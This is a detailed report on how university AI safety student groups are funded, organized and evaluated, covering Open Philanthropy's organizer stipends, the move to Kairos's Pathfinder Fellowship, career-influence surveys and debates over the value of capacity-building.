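The group has replaced its study groups with standalone workshops of two or three hours, each on one topic. Twenty-two course participants came to a workshop on AI security. Organizers are also helping ARENA write short exercises on subjects such as attacks on language models. They say the workshops take far fewer resources and do as much for motivated people as the study groups did. However, the earlier programme kept only two people out of 40, so matching it would be a modest achievement.

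The introductory curriculum is becoming less technical. Georgia Tech's *AI Safety Fellowship* (2025) advertised questions such as how to express human values in a formula that an AI system optimizes and how to understand a model's inner workings. The course ended with an optional project, ranging from a blog post to a short conference paper. Organizers now want to spend more time on strategy and on why AI safety matters, and less on individual papers. They plan the same change for their talks, because audiences struggled to follow researchers' technical talks about their own work. BlueDot Impact had already moved its first course in this direction.

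The organizers are also giving priority to in-person cohorts. Because so many participants skipped the readings, they may lengthen the meetings so people can read there. Between the second and third sessions, an organizer will take each cohort to a coffee shop for an informal conversation. The organizers suggest starting technical cohorts with 10 to 12 people and policy cohorts with six to eight, so that five or six remain after the usual dropouts.

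These changes are all due at about the same time, so if attendance improves next year, the group won't know which of them helped. It will have enough cohorts to learn more by introducing some changes in only half of them, as the Harvard and MIT organizers did when they tried different readings in different sections.

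## Who pays for student groups, and how that changed

An organizer who leads a weekly cohort, meets newcomers one-to-one and plans events can easily spend ten hours a week on a student group. From 2022 to 2024, Open Philanthropy paid many students for this time through its University Organizer Fellowship, which was a grant and did not involve a course.

### What the organizer fellowship paid for

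The Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that supports the movement's local groups, ran a similar programme until Open Philanthropy took over in mid-2022. Open Philanthropy extended it to groups on AI safety, forecasting and other subjects, at universities almost anywhere. Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel, who announced the programme for Open Philanthropy, hoped these groups would attract students who were not drawn to effective altruism. Zabel also expected paid organizers to seem less odd in an AI safety group, because people associate AI with well-paid technology jobs, whereas an effective altruism group implicitly claims to know the best use of money.

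Open Philanthropy said it typically paid undergraduate organizers in the United States $21 to $27 an hour and other part-time organizers $25 to $32. The first published rates for undergraduates had been equivalent to as much as about $40 an hour. Open Philanthropy usually paid a lump sum based on the hours an organizer expected to work, so an undergraduate who planned to work ten hours a week for 30 weeks at $24 an hour would get $7,200. Organizers could spend up to a tenth of their paid time studying their group's subject. Full-time organizers in the United States started at $5,500 to $7,000 a month, plus $10,000 a year for health insurance. Groups could also apply for expenses, commonly $2,000 to $40,000 a year.

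By the time of the announcement, Open Philanthropy had evaluated 78 organizers and offered money to 47. Bergal preferred organizers who understood their subject over those who were merely ambitious, because an energetic organizer with a weak understanding could misinform more people. After a commenter pointed out that the original criteria did not require organizers to care about their group's aims, Bergal added that requirement.

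Bergal encouraged students to apply even if they would have done the same work for free, arguing that people generally do better work when they are paid. In Zabel's hypothetical example, raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour makes a group 5 percentage points more likely to be very strong instead of average. The raise costs $4,500 a year for an organizer who works 300 hours, so Open Philanthropy would spend $90,000 on raises for 20 organizers to get one more very strong group, on average. Zabel was confident that such a raise would be cost-effective, but did not publish the underlying estimates, partly because they included sensitive judgements about the value of different kinds of work.

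By April 2024, Open Philanthropy had recommended about $5.9 million for organizers in the fellowship. The money supported groups on effective altruism, rationality, specific problems such as AI safety, and longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future should be a priority. Open Philanthropy did not say how much went to AI safety groups or to any other kind. The total also excludes some of the largest grants to student groups, such as the $1.17 million grant for the Harvard and MIT groups in October 2024, which was about a fifth of the fellowship's total.

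### Why undergraduates lost their stipends

In late 2024, Open Philanthropy (2024) announced that effective altruism groups would have to apply to the Centre for Effective Altruism for funding from 2025, while AI safety groups would still apply to Open Philanthropy. Undergraduates in any group could no longer apply for stipends. Groups could still get money for food, retreats and other expenses, and non-students could still be paid to organize full time.

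The announcement originally ended stipends for graduate students too. In January 2025, Open Philanthropy called this an oversight and restored them for groups outside effective altruism. It explained that paying graduate students is less unusual and that, on average, they have more valuable alternative uses for their time.

Funding for effective altruism groups moved from Open Philanthropy to the Centre for Effective Altruism mostly for administrative reasons. Small grants to students take a lot of staff time, and Open Philanthropy had little other contact with the organizers. The Centre for Effective Altruism already mentored them and ran their retreats.

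Ending undergraduate stipends was a harder decision, and Open Philanthropy based it partly on surveys of organizers it had funded. On average, the organizers said stipends made them more motivated and effective and led them to spend more hours on their groups. Some could not have organized at all without the money. Open Philanthropy described the overall effect as "not enormous" but "substantive".

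The same surveys indicated that other students often had a mildly to moderately negative view of the stipends, so some organizers avoided mentioning them. Student groups in other fields rarely pay undergraduates for part-time organizing, and Open Philanthropy did not want organizers who were already explaining unconventional ideas to have to defend their pay as well. It thought food and retreats were better value, though these were also unusual at some universities.

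Open Philanthropy published no figures from these surveys, not even the number of respondents. The organizers had a financial reason to call the stipends useful, so their reports of disapproval are more convincing than their reports of benefits. But they could only guess how many students stayed away because of the stipends, and nobody appears to have asked those students.

Zabel had foreseen the problem in 2022 but reached the opposite conclusion, preferring to explain unusual decisions rather than avoid good ones "out of fear of social censure". Zabel had also called higher pay an experiment to try for a few years, so reviewing it in 2024 was reasonable. But the 2022 argument was that better pay would produce more very strong groups, and Open Philanthropy did not report whether it had.

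### Two objections to the decision

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected that Open Philanthropy was making less cost-effective grants in order to look frugal. He argued that if paying organizers is a good use of money, stopping means spending more elsewhere to achieve the same results. He also thought that stopping would damage the groups' reputation. An organizer could previously have defended the stipend as worth its cost, but would now have to explain why a movement devoted to cost-effectiveness had given up something effective because it looked strange.

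Another commenter replied that this argument was circular, because Open Philanthropy had included the effect on reputation when it judged what would do the most good, and so had not compromised its principles. Habryka answered that an organization could justify almost any inconsistency this way. He added that students were supposed to learn about cost-effectiveness from these groups, so assuming that they could not understand it seemed a bad start.

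A third commenter questioned whether stipends had been cost-effective. Paid organizers may do more than volunteers, but the stipend also pays for hours they would have worked anyway. Suppose a student would volunteer for six hours a week and works nine when paid $24 an hour. The group gets three extra hours for $216, or $72 each. If the student could not have organized at all without the stipend, all nine hours are extra and cost $24 each. Open Philanthropy found both kinds of organizer in its surveys but did not publish how many there were of each, so outsiders cannot tell which example is closer to the average.

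The other main objection was that students who need to earn money would have less chance to organize. Running a group provides experience and contacts that help in a competitive job market, and students with family support can more easily do it unpaid. One commenter suggested keeping stipends for organizers with financial need, capped at the university's usual student wage. Open Philanthropy could have identified these students by checking whether they received need-based financial aid or were giving up a part-time job to organize.

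This proposal also partly addresses the doubts about cost-effectiveness. Students who would otherwise need a paid job are the most likely to stop organizing without a stipend, so paying only them should add more organizing hours for the same money. Paying some members of a student club would still be awkward, and organizers might have to reveal their finances to get the money. But many universities already offer paid jobs to students with financial need. Nobody from Open Philanthropy responded to the proposal in the discussion.

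Commenters had also raised financial need when the programme began. One warned in 2022 that first- and second-year students might feel presumptuous asking for payment, especially those it would help most. Another had seen capable student organizers leave for part-time jobs they were overqualified for. Open Philanthropy restored graduate stipends on the grounds that graduate students give up more to organize. That reasoning applies equally to undergraduates who would have to give up paid work.

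### The transfer to Kairos

In the first half of 2025, Open Philanthropy still funded student groups on AI safety, biosecurity and forecasting. Groups commonly requested $2,000 to $10,000 a year for expenses, though some larger groups needed more. In July, Open Philanthropy closed the programme and passed most AI safety groups to Kairos.

Open Philanthropy explained that organizers benefit from more active support than it had provided, and that nobody had previously been ready to take over the funding. Kairos, founded in mid-2024, already ran the Fieldbuilder Support Program, which paired student organizers with experienced ones who spent at least three weeks helping them plan the semester. According to Kairos, the program supported organizers at more than 35 universities. Open Philanthropy had also funded Kairos directly, and Good Ventures lists a grant of $886,285 for Kairos's advising,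 workshops, residencies and mentoring for AI safety groups.

The new Pathfinder Fellowship combined this mentoring with the funding that had come from Open Philanthropy. Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) wrote in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* that a small organization could respond better to each group's needs. Pathfinder accepts only groups focused on AI safety or policy, so biosecurity and forecasting groups lost the dedicated programme that had been open to them.

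### How Pathfinder works

Students anywhere can apply to Pathfinder if they help lead an AI safety group or plan to start one. They need to know enough to explain the main risks to a beginner. Each accepted organizer gets a mentor, who has typically run a university group for at least a year. According to Kairos, the two have an hour-long call once a week for three weeks, then monthly or bimonthly calls. With monthly calls, an organizer would get about six hours of individual advice in a semester. Organizers also get workshops and contact with each other.

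A group first gets $500. The organizers then draft a budget with their mentor's help, and Kairos uses it to decide on longer-term funding. Most groups spend the money through a card with a fixed limit, whereas Open Philanthropy used to pay grants into organizers' bank accounts. Kairos provides the cards through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that acts as the groups' fiscal sponsor, which means it handles money for projects that have no legal status of their own. With this arrangement, organizers don't have to treat the group's money as a personal grant when they file their taxes, and Kairos can see what groups buy.

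Experienced organizers who need money but not advice can apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant instead. These grants can cover a group's general budget or a single activity, such as a hackathon. Kairos' *Apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant* explains that groups with their own legal entity receive a grant instead of a card. Being an official university club does not count.

Some graduate students can still get stipends for organizing. For spring 2026, Kairos asked support grant applicants how many graduate organizers would work at least 15 hours a week. If this was the minimum for a stipend, it was much higher than Open Philanthropy's old minimum of ten hours a semester.

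Support grants are not always quick. In *Pathfinder Support Grants*, Kairos promised a decision within a month, but on the application form for spring 2026 it promised only to process applications by February 2 if they arrived by November 23. Many American universities start their spring semester in January, when clubs recruit new members. Open Philanthropy had aimed to review applications within six weeks.

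### The 2026 rounds and their results

Pathfinder had two rounds for 2026, with applications closing in November 2025 for spring and on July 28, 2026 for autumn. According to Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!*, the autumn application took about an hour and included recorded answers to two questions. Kairos planned to make most decisions without a further call, announce them on August 3 and start the programme on August 7.

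The number of organizers that Kairos supports each semester has grown from 15 in its early days to over 100. Either more groups want its help or Kairos has become better at finding them, but the growth doesn't measure what the help achieves. Participants credit Kairos with large effects. João, an organizer at Fundação Getulio Vargas in Brazil, believes his group would not exist without the programme, and that if it did, it would have about a fifth of the impact. Kairos chose this quote for its Pathfinder page, so it isn't good evidence of how a typical organizer would answer.

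Kairos's strongest reported result is the roughly 80 people it traced to full-time jobs. An AI agent searched for past participants' current jobs, and staff checked each match. Kairos calls the count conservative because it included only organizations it considered committed to AI safety. But the 80 also include people from its other programmes, such as SPAR, and Kairos has not said how many came through Pathfinder. To judge Pathfinder, Kairos would also need to trace the members of the groups it supports, since those groups exist mainly to help members enter the field.

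Kairos has since grown from three staff in January 2026 to 12 by September, and it hoped to reach 18 by the end of the year. It is building a separate team for university groups, which could give organizers more attention. But it is also starting an incubator, a recruitment database and more workshops, and one commenter worried that it was taking on too many projects at once.

### Has the funder's view of student groups changed?

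Open Philanthropy said both in 2024 and in 2025 that it valued student groups as much as before. Its confidence came partly from surveys in which people working in the field credited student groups with influencing their careers. The changes it announced were to who handled the money and what groups could spend it on:

| | 2022–2024 | First half of 2025 | Since July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who funds AI safety groups directly | Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy | Mostly Kairos |
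| Undergraduate stipends | Yes | No new ones | No |
| Graduate stipends | Yes | Yes | For selected organizers |
| Group expenses | Yes | Yes | Yes, usually by card |
| Who funds effective altruism groups | Open Philanthropy | Centre for Effective Altruism | Centre for Effective Altruism |

The money still comes from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In 2026 it gave Kairos $50 million for two years of work. Kairos has $9.5 million to support university groups over two years, equal to 19% of the grant.

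Funding for AI safety groups appears to have increased. From its launch in mid-2022 to April 2024, the organizer fellowship gave about $3.4 million a year to groups of all kinds. Kairos will have $4.75 million a year for AI safety groups alone. In autumn 2025, Kairos had reported only a little over $1.4 million in grants to university groups, but did not say what period this covered.

However, these figures may not cover the same things. Kairos has not said whether the $9.5 million includes staff or workshops. If each of the nearly 100 groups got $10,000 a year, the top of the common range in early 2025, the total would be only about $1 million. The remaining $3.75 million could pay for larger groups, graduate stipends and the full-time regional organizers Kairos is considering.

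Some groups probably lost funding before this increase. Covarrubias and Topaz had promised in 2025 to fund groups at about the same level as before, but undergraduate stipends had already ended. A group with $7,500 in expenses and three undergraduates on stipends of $7,200 each would have received $29,100 a year under the original programme, but only $7,500 without the stipends, a cut of almost three-quarters. Such a cut would not necessarily mean that Open Philanthropy valued the group less.

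The larger budget since then suggests that the funder has not lost confidence in student groups. But a funder with more money can spend more on groups even if it now ranks them lower among the programmes it could support. Kairos attributes its expansion partly to the greater availability of funding and partly to its new belief that promising beginners can become useful within months.

Paying 100 undergraduates $7,200 each would cost $720,000 a year, about 15% of Kairos's annual budget for groups, so a shortage of money does not explain why they are still unpaid. Kairos is instead looking for other people to do some of their work. It funds the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, run by Chin and Rodskog, who consider the time commitment one of the two main obstacles to starting a group and may therefore lend founders experienced organizers. This would reduce the founder's workload, but a student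 who needs a paid job would still have to find one elsewhere.

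## What the funder's surveys show and how it now values groups

In 2020 and 2023, Open Philanthropy surveyed people with promising careers about what had influenced them. Its confidence in student groups came partly from these surveys. It later stopped paying undergraduate organizers and passed most AI safety groups to Kairos.

### How the 2020 survey worked

Eli Rose and Claire Zabel ran the first survey between September and November 2020. According to Rose's *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (2021), they wanted to learn which programmes had helped people do valuable work, so that Open Philanthropy could make better grants. People could take part only by invitation. Advisers in AI safety, biosecurity and several other fields suggested people whose careers had come to look especially valuable since mid-2017, and Zabel adjusted the list. As a guide, advisers were to suggest someone only if they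 would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organization to keep that person in the field.

Of the 242 people invited, 217 (about 90%) answered. Open Philanthropy offered them $200 each for answering questions that Rose guessed took a typical person three hours. So few people declined that non-response can't have distorted the results much, but the choice of whom to invite could have, especially since some advisers worked at organizations that respondents would be rating. According to Rose, 61% of respondents had studied at one of 15 top-ranked universities, and 39% had a doctorate or were working towards one.

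Respondents first listed, in their own words, anything since their early teens that had increased the good they expected to do. They had to compare themselves with people of similar ability and background, such as siblings or classmates, and then pick the four most important items. About 62% of the 867 answers were things like "supportive family" or "the EA community" rather than a specific person, organization, book or meeting place.

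Later, respondents rated 34 organizations, written works and meeting places that Open Philanthropy had chosen in advance. Staff gave 1 point for "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot", with matching negative scores for harm. A respondent who marked a programme as both slightly harmful and helpful contributed (−1 + 3)/2 = 1 point. Staff also calculated a second version of each result that gave more weight to people with more promising careers, but they never published the weights.

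The results depended on whether people answered in their own words or chose from a list. In the weighted results, local groups, including student groups, came first or tied for first with 80,000 Hours when people answered in their own words, but fourth or seventh when they used the list. Open Philanthropy came first or second with the list and 13th or 15th without it. Respondents knew who was running the survey, and staff could see their names. Rose also checked 50 respondents in detail and found that about a fifth had named one organization, work or group in their own words, then preferred a different one after seeing the list.

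### What the 2020 survey found about student groups

Respondents mentioned 66 groups, almost all of them connected with effective altruism. Only a few focused on a single topic such as AI safety. The table shows how Rose divided the points that all local groups received:

| Groups | Share of points | Share after weighting careers |
|---|---|---|
| All university groups | 64% | 76% |
| Groups at 15 top-ranked universities | 56% | 61% |
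| Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |

The four leading universities had some of the oldest groups, while some other top universities had none until 2016 or later. Well-connected advisers would also know many people at those four. The figures therefore don't show that a new group at Harvard would achieve more than a new one elsewhere. Rose took the uneven results as a sign that groups at universities such as Princeton and MIT might be able to achieve much more.

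Many respondents had founded or run the groups they credited, and some wrote that organizing had drawn them further into the field. This is good evidence that running a group can change the organizer's career, but weaker evidence about the far larger number of students who come to the meetings.

Before the survey, Rose and Zabel thought that a few programmes might have had more than 100 times as much effect as the rest. Instead, the highest-scoring items received about 40 times as many points as the lowest, and none received more than 10% of the total. This made them more confident that many programmes were useful. But they did not adjust the scores for size or cost, so the results can't show whether another $10,000 would do more good at a student group or at 80,000 Hours.

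### The 2023 survey

Open Philanthropy repeated the survey in 2023 with 329 respondents. They included employees of AI companies, staff at technical, policy and capacity-building organizations, and people early in their careers who seemed promising. Asya Bergal, who published some of the results in 2026, does not say how many people received an invitation, so the response rate is unknown. Respondents again named their four most important influences without a list to choose from.

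| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences (EAG and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on AI and rationality | 37 | 11% |
| Redwood Research | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals online | 5 | 2% |

60% of respondents named at least one programme or organization that Bergal's team was funding. 80,000 Hours cites this result as evidence that recruiting and training people works. It has a stake in that conclusion, since it receives money from the same funder and came second in the survey.

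Bergal acknowledges that the sample was ad hoc. Some respondents came through capacity-building organizations, and people found that way are more likely than others to credit such organizations. Respondents also knew that Open Philanthropy was asking, which may have led them to think of programmes it paid for.

### Why the survey doesn't rank groups above courses

University groups received 82 mentions and the Cambridge course only five, but the groups had started much earlier. The 2023 answers mostly reflect what happened to people between 2020 and 2022, and the course began only in 2021. In the 2020 survey, Rose had noticed that people often took two to four years after first hearing about effective altruism to become involved enough for an adviser to recommend them, so many of the course's early participants would still have been too new to the field to be recommended in 2023.

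The two categories also differ in breadth. "University groups" combines every campus, and a respondent might have been thinking of a discussion course, a friendship or a year as an organizer. The other category covers one online course. Someone who studied the same curriculum in a Harvard classroom would probably have credited the Harvard group. Most of the groups that respondents could have joined by 2022 were effective altruism groups, and groups devoted to AI safety had barely begun, so the 25% is little evidence about AI safety groups.

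The comparison also depends on how many people each programme reached. The Cambridge team admitted about 520 people to the first three rounds of its course, so five is about 1%. Nobody knows how many students the groups reached. If they reached 10,000, then 82 is 0.8%, and the course did slightly better per person. If they reached 2,000, then 82 is about 4%, and the groups did about four times better.

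Respondents could also name only four influences, so a course that modestly influenced many people could do a lot of good and still rarely be named.

### A share of successful people is not a success rate

Open Philanthropy surveyed people who were already doing well and asked them to look back. Rose described the 2020 data as "primarily data about success stories", with very little about people who had started towards this work and turned away. The surveys therefore don't show what share of group members later do valuable work, which a student deciding whether to join a group needs to know.

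A survey of people working in a field doesn't measure what share of the students taught by student groups entered it. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 people in a field credit a student group. Those 250 would be 5% of the students if groups had taught 5,000, but only 0.5% if they had taught 50,000, and the survey result would be 25% either way. Similarly, nearly all engaged members of Georgia Tech's group had taken the introductory course, but most people who took the course never became engaged members.

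Another funder of student groups did start with the members. In its 2020 annual review, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) described a survey of 145 members of effective altruism groups that had received ten of its larger grants in 2019. Staff judged how much difference the group had probably made to each person:

| Effect of the group | Members | Share of the 145 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3 | 2% |
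| Moderate | 19 | 13% |
| Weak | 64 | 44% |
| No case of impact identified | 59 | 41% |

CEA was judging its own grants, and it thought these were somewhat less promising than its later ones. Even so, the result helps put Open Philanthropy's in perspective, because a quarter of the successful people in a field can credit student groups even if a group strongly affects only about one member in 50.

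The ranking also depends on who is asked. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which did not require an invitation, drew about ten times as many respondents as Open Philanthropy's survey that year. When asked what had most helped them to have a positive impact, 37.1% of EA Survey respondents named the 80,000 Hours website and 25.6% named effective altruism groups.

### Bergal's case for capacity-building

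When Bergal joined Open Philanthropy in 2021, she split her time between grants for technical research and capacity-building. She moved to capacity-building full time because she thought that team was several times, perhaps ten times, more effective. By 2026 she thought the opportunities in technical research had improved considerably, but she still considered capacity-building "massively underrated". Her team had 11 staff, a third of the funder's AI grantmakers, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

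Bergal's main argument is that someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to work on AI safety nearly doubles their own contribution, because they lose only that time and add the friend's whole career. She points out that this depends on how valuable the person's own work would have been and how easy it is to persuade equally talented people. She offers the surveys as evidence on the second question. On the first, she has no rigorous way to compare the person's own work with persuading others, and relies on her own and her colleagues' intuitions.

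The value of a student group depends heavily on how much it changes students' chances of entering the field. Suppose an organizer gives up a year of research to teach 100 students, and the course makes each of them one percentage point more likely to enter the field. On average, it adds one person. If that person stays for ten years and is half as productive as the organizer, the field gains the equivalent of five years of the organizer's work for the one year given up. If the course makes each student only 0.2 points more likely to enter, the field gains one year, just enough to make up for the lost research. The surveys show that groups influence some people, but they can't distinguish an effect of one percentage point from one of 0.2.

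Bergal also collected the stories of nine people whose work she values, including Adam Kaufman and Gabriel Wu of the Harvard group. At least seven of the nine had been part of a campus group or a similar student community, but they described different kinds of help. Neel Nanda, who now does research at Google DeepMind, had expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street. Friends in Cambridge's effective altruism group, a call with 80,000 Hours and a year of internships led Nanda to AI safety instead. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, guessed that the people at Oxford had sped up the process of taking AI safety seriously by about six months. The difference between redirecting a career, as in Nanda's account, and accelerating one, as in Brewer's, also matters in BlueDot's study of its 2022 course.

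Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, took the first AI Safety Fundamentals course. When asked to rank the influences that mattered most, Kidd put the University of Queensland's effective altruism group first and did not mention the course. Kidd had helped run the Queensland group, so this is another case of a group changing an organizer's career.

Bergal concludes from this evidence that university groups and workshops for young people are still "extremely neglected relative to their historic impact". She said this while encouraging readers to apply for jobs at Kairos, and her broader complaint is that too few talented people want to do capacity-building. Money is less of a problem, as Coefficient Giving's large grant to Kairos shows.

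The main weakness of relying on the groups' "historic" record is that it comes mostly from effective altruism groups, while the groups Kairos supports focus on AI safety. Bergal warns against assuming that what worked before 2023 works equally well now, and notes that more people today discover AI safety directly. She still believes that groups in general have a large effect, but she cites no survey more recent than 2023. Her short list of projects she would like to see includes retreats where students meet professionals, but no new introductory courses for students.

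Bergal asked four people who do not work on capacity-building to comment on her argument, two from Coefficient Giving and two from Redwood Research. All were favourable. Bergal thinks many recent hires at research and policy organizations could start or help lead a capacity-building organization and would do more good that way. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood did not know how many had the ability, but he thought those who did should seriously consider it.

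### Newcomers may be too late

The multiplier argument assumes that a recruit has a long career ahead. One commenter on Bergal's post guessed that half the people who began serious study of AI safety in the following year would never catch up with AI systems at research. The commenter expected AI to match top human experts by 2028 and would already give less priority to programmes for beginners.

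Another commenter replied that people in AI safety do most of their good by helping others understand what is happening, or by building tools that help governments and companies coordinate, rather than through research. The first commenter accepted that the objection is much weaker for policy and communications, but added that newcomers who can't contribute to research will struggle to find mentors, because a mentor gains nothing from working with them.

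Bergal answered that the delay is often short. She has seen people, including some university students, start useful work less than a year after getting involved, and she thinks the objection applies mainly to programmes for high-school students. That timing agrees with Kairos's estimate for its most promising participants, but Bergal doesn't say what share of beginners start useful work that quickly.

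Short timelines also reduce the benefit of each recruit. In the example of the organizer with 100 students, the added person contributed ten years of half-productive work. If only the next two years matter, that contribution falls to the equivalent of one full year, which is what the organizer gave up, and any time spent in training makes it a net loss. A group can still have a net benefit by finding people who already have useful skills, which favours graduate students and professionals over first-year undergraduates, and policy courses over technical ones.

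### Recruits may make AI more powerful

Some people who learn about AI through a safety group take jobs that advance its capabilities. One reply to this concern uses a hypothetical example in which the world has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group. The number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher falls from 10 to 7, even though half the recruits went into capabilities. This is persuasive if safety depends on the balance between the two kinds of work. It is less persuasive if the danger comes from how fast companies advance AI, because the programme has also made the capabilities workforce 5% larger.

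The real proportion is probably much better than half. In the MATS alumni survey, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control and 1.4% on capabilities, a ratio of about 35 to 1. Someone at MATS who cited tracking of alumni over time later put the ratio of safety jobs to capabilities jobs at 8 to 1. The same person thought one typical safety researcher might offset the harm from 100 capabilities researchers, or perhaps only ten. MATS looks clearly beneficial on either assumption, but both are guesses. Nobody has published a similar ratio for student groups, which admit many people who are simply excited about AI.

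Another commenter questioned the categories. A survey of job titles would count research that makes today's models more reliable as safety work, but that research may also help companies build stronger models sooner, without solving the problems that much more capable systems will pose.

One commenter took this criticism furthest, arguing that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all owe their existence, in a loose sense, to earlier efforts to get people thinking about AI risk. If so, capacity-building may have done more harm than good. Bergal replied that anyone who blames the movement for the companies must also credit it for its work to prepare the world for the danger. She thinks that without the movement, the world would not have gained much time and would have understood the risks less well. That judgement cannot be tested. Her argument about the future is stronger. AI now attracts so much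 money and talent, she says, that a student group can hardly speed it up by much.

### Powerful institutions attract recruits

In the same discussion, Oliver Habryka of LessWrong said it was plausible, though not obvious, that capacity-building has done much more harm than good so far, if the founding of the AI companies counts against it. He thought some kinds of capacity-building are predictably very harmful and others predictably very good, and said he could predict fairly confidently which kinds of programme would turn out badly. When another commenter asked which they were, he gave only a rough test based on whether a programme sends people into jobs that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, or into jobs that reward them for helping people understand the situation accurately.

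The objection affects how to count success. Bergal lists Wu's alignment job at OpenAI as an example of valuable work. Someone applying Habryka's test might worry about the same job, because OpenAI also rewards its staff for helping it compete. When a programme reports how many alumni work at leading AI companies, some readers will therefore see evidence of benefit and others evidence of harm.

Bergal recommends judging each project separately, since a person can distrust some kinds of capacity-building and support others. 80,000 Hours gives similar advice and argues that these programmes mostly help people think through their options rather than pushing them towards one job. Both replies are reasonable, but organizers have limited control over where their members end up working. Students from these groups will see job advertisements from AI companies that pay far more than nonprofits. Groups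 could at least discuss these incentives openly and report what kind of work their alumni do, as well as who employs them.

### There may not be enough places

According to 80,000 Hours, Kairos and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, estimate that programmes will train about 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026. That is more than the roughly 1,000 people 80,000 Hours counted in the whole field in 2025, although people who complete two fellowships may be counted twice. Introductory courses send more people towards the same fellowships. If the number of research jobs grows slowly, another student who wants to be a researcher may mostly add to the number of rejected applicants.

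80,000 Hours replies that there can be a shortage of qualified people even when many apply. Some jobs attract hundreds of applications, but only a few applicants have the necessary skills, and those few tend to receive several offers. Helping one more person reach that standard could then make a large difference, but adding a hundred unqualified applicants would not. An introductory course adds a qualified applicant only if it finds someone exceptional or leads to much better training.

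A second reply is that the field needs more than researchers. Kairos and Constellation expect only about 300 fellows in other kinds of work, compared with the 2,000 in research. When the policy institute IAPS advertised a three-month fellowship, it received thousands of applications in one round, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. Student organizers already have some of the right experience for such jobs, but most participants in Kairos's Pathfinder programme have gone on to research roles, which already attract more applicants.

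Part of the reason may be that recruiting and training others looks like a risky career. 80,000 Hours says its median pay is lower than that of technical work and that it prepares people less well for jobs outside AI safety. One commenter on Bergal's post suggested that the funder insure people it encourages to start projects, paying them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if they fail and can't find another decent job. The commenter expected few people to need the money for long.

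The number of jobs also depends on funders, and Coefficient Giving has been expanding. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts the funder's 2024 commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $168 million, and says the funder now gives substantially more and decides faster. It also announces a search for people to start ambitious new organizations. By September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* was inviting founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns."

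New organizations would create jobs for some of the people now leaving fellowships, but grantmakers must first assess and fund them. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, estimates that one new grantmaker could direct more than $30 million in the first year, enough to pay dozens or hundreds of people to work full time. Without that grantmaker, the money would usually go unspent. Founders and grantmakers need judgement and experience that few students have, so introductory courses can do little to fix the shortage of them, even though beginners' prospects partly depend on it.

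The funding is not certain, because many of the field's donors hold much of their wealth in the leading AI companies or in others that depend on AI. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading companies lost about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from Claude for the chance of such a crash, and said their own guess would have been higher. Another suggested that a crash might matter less than it seems, because it could slow AI progress and make the need for the money less urgent. Even so, a student who had just turned down another career for a grant-funded job would be out of work if the grant ended.
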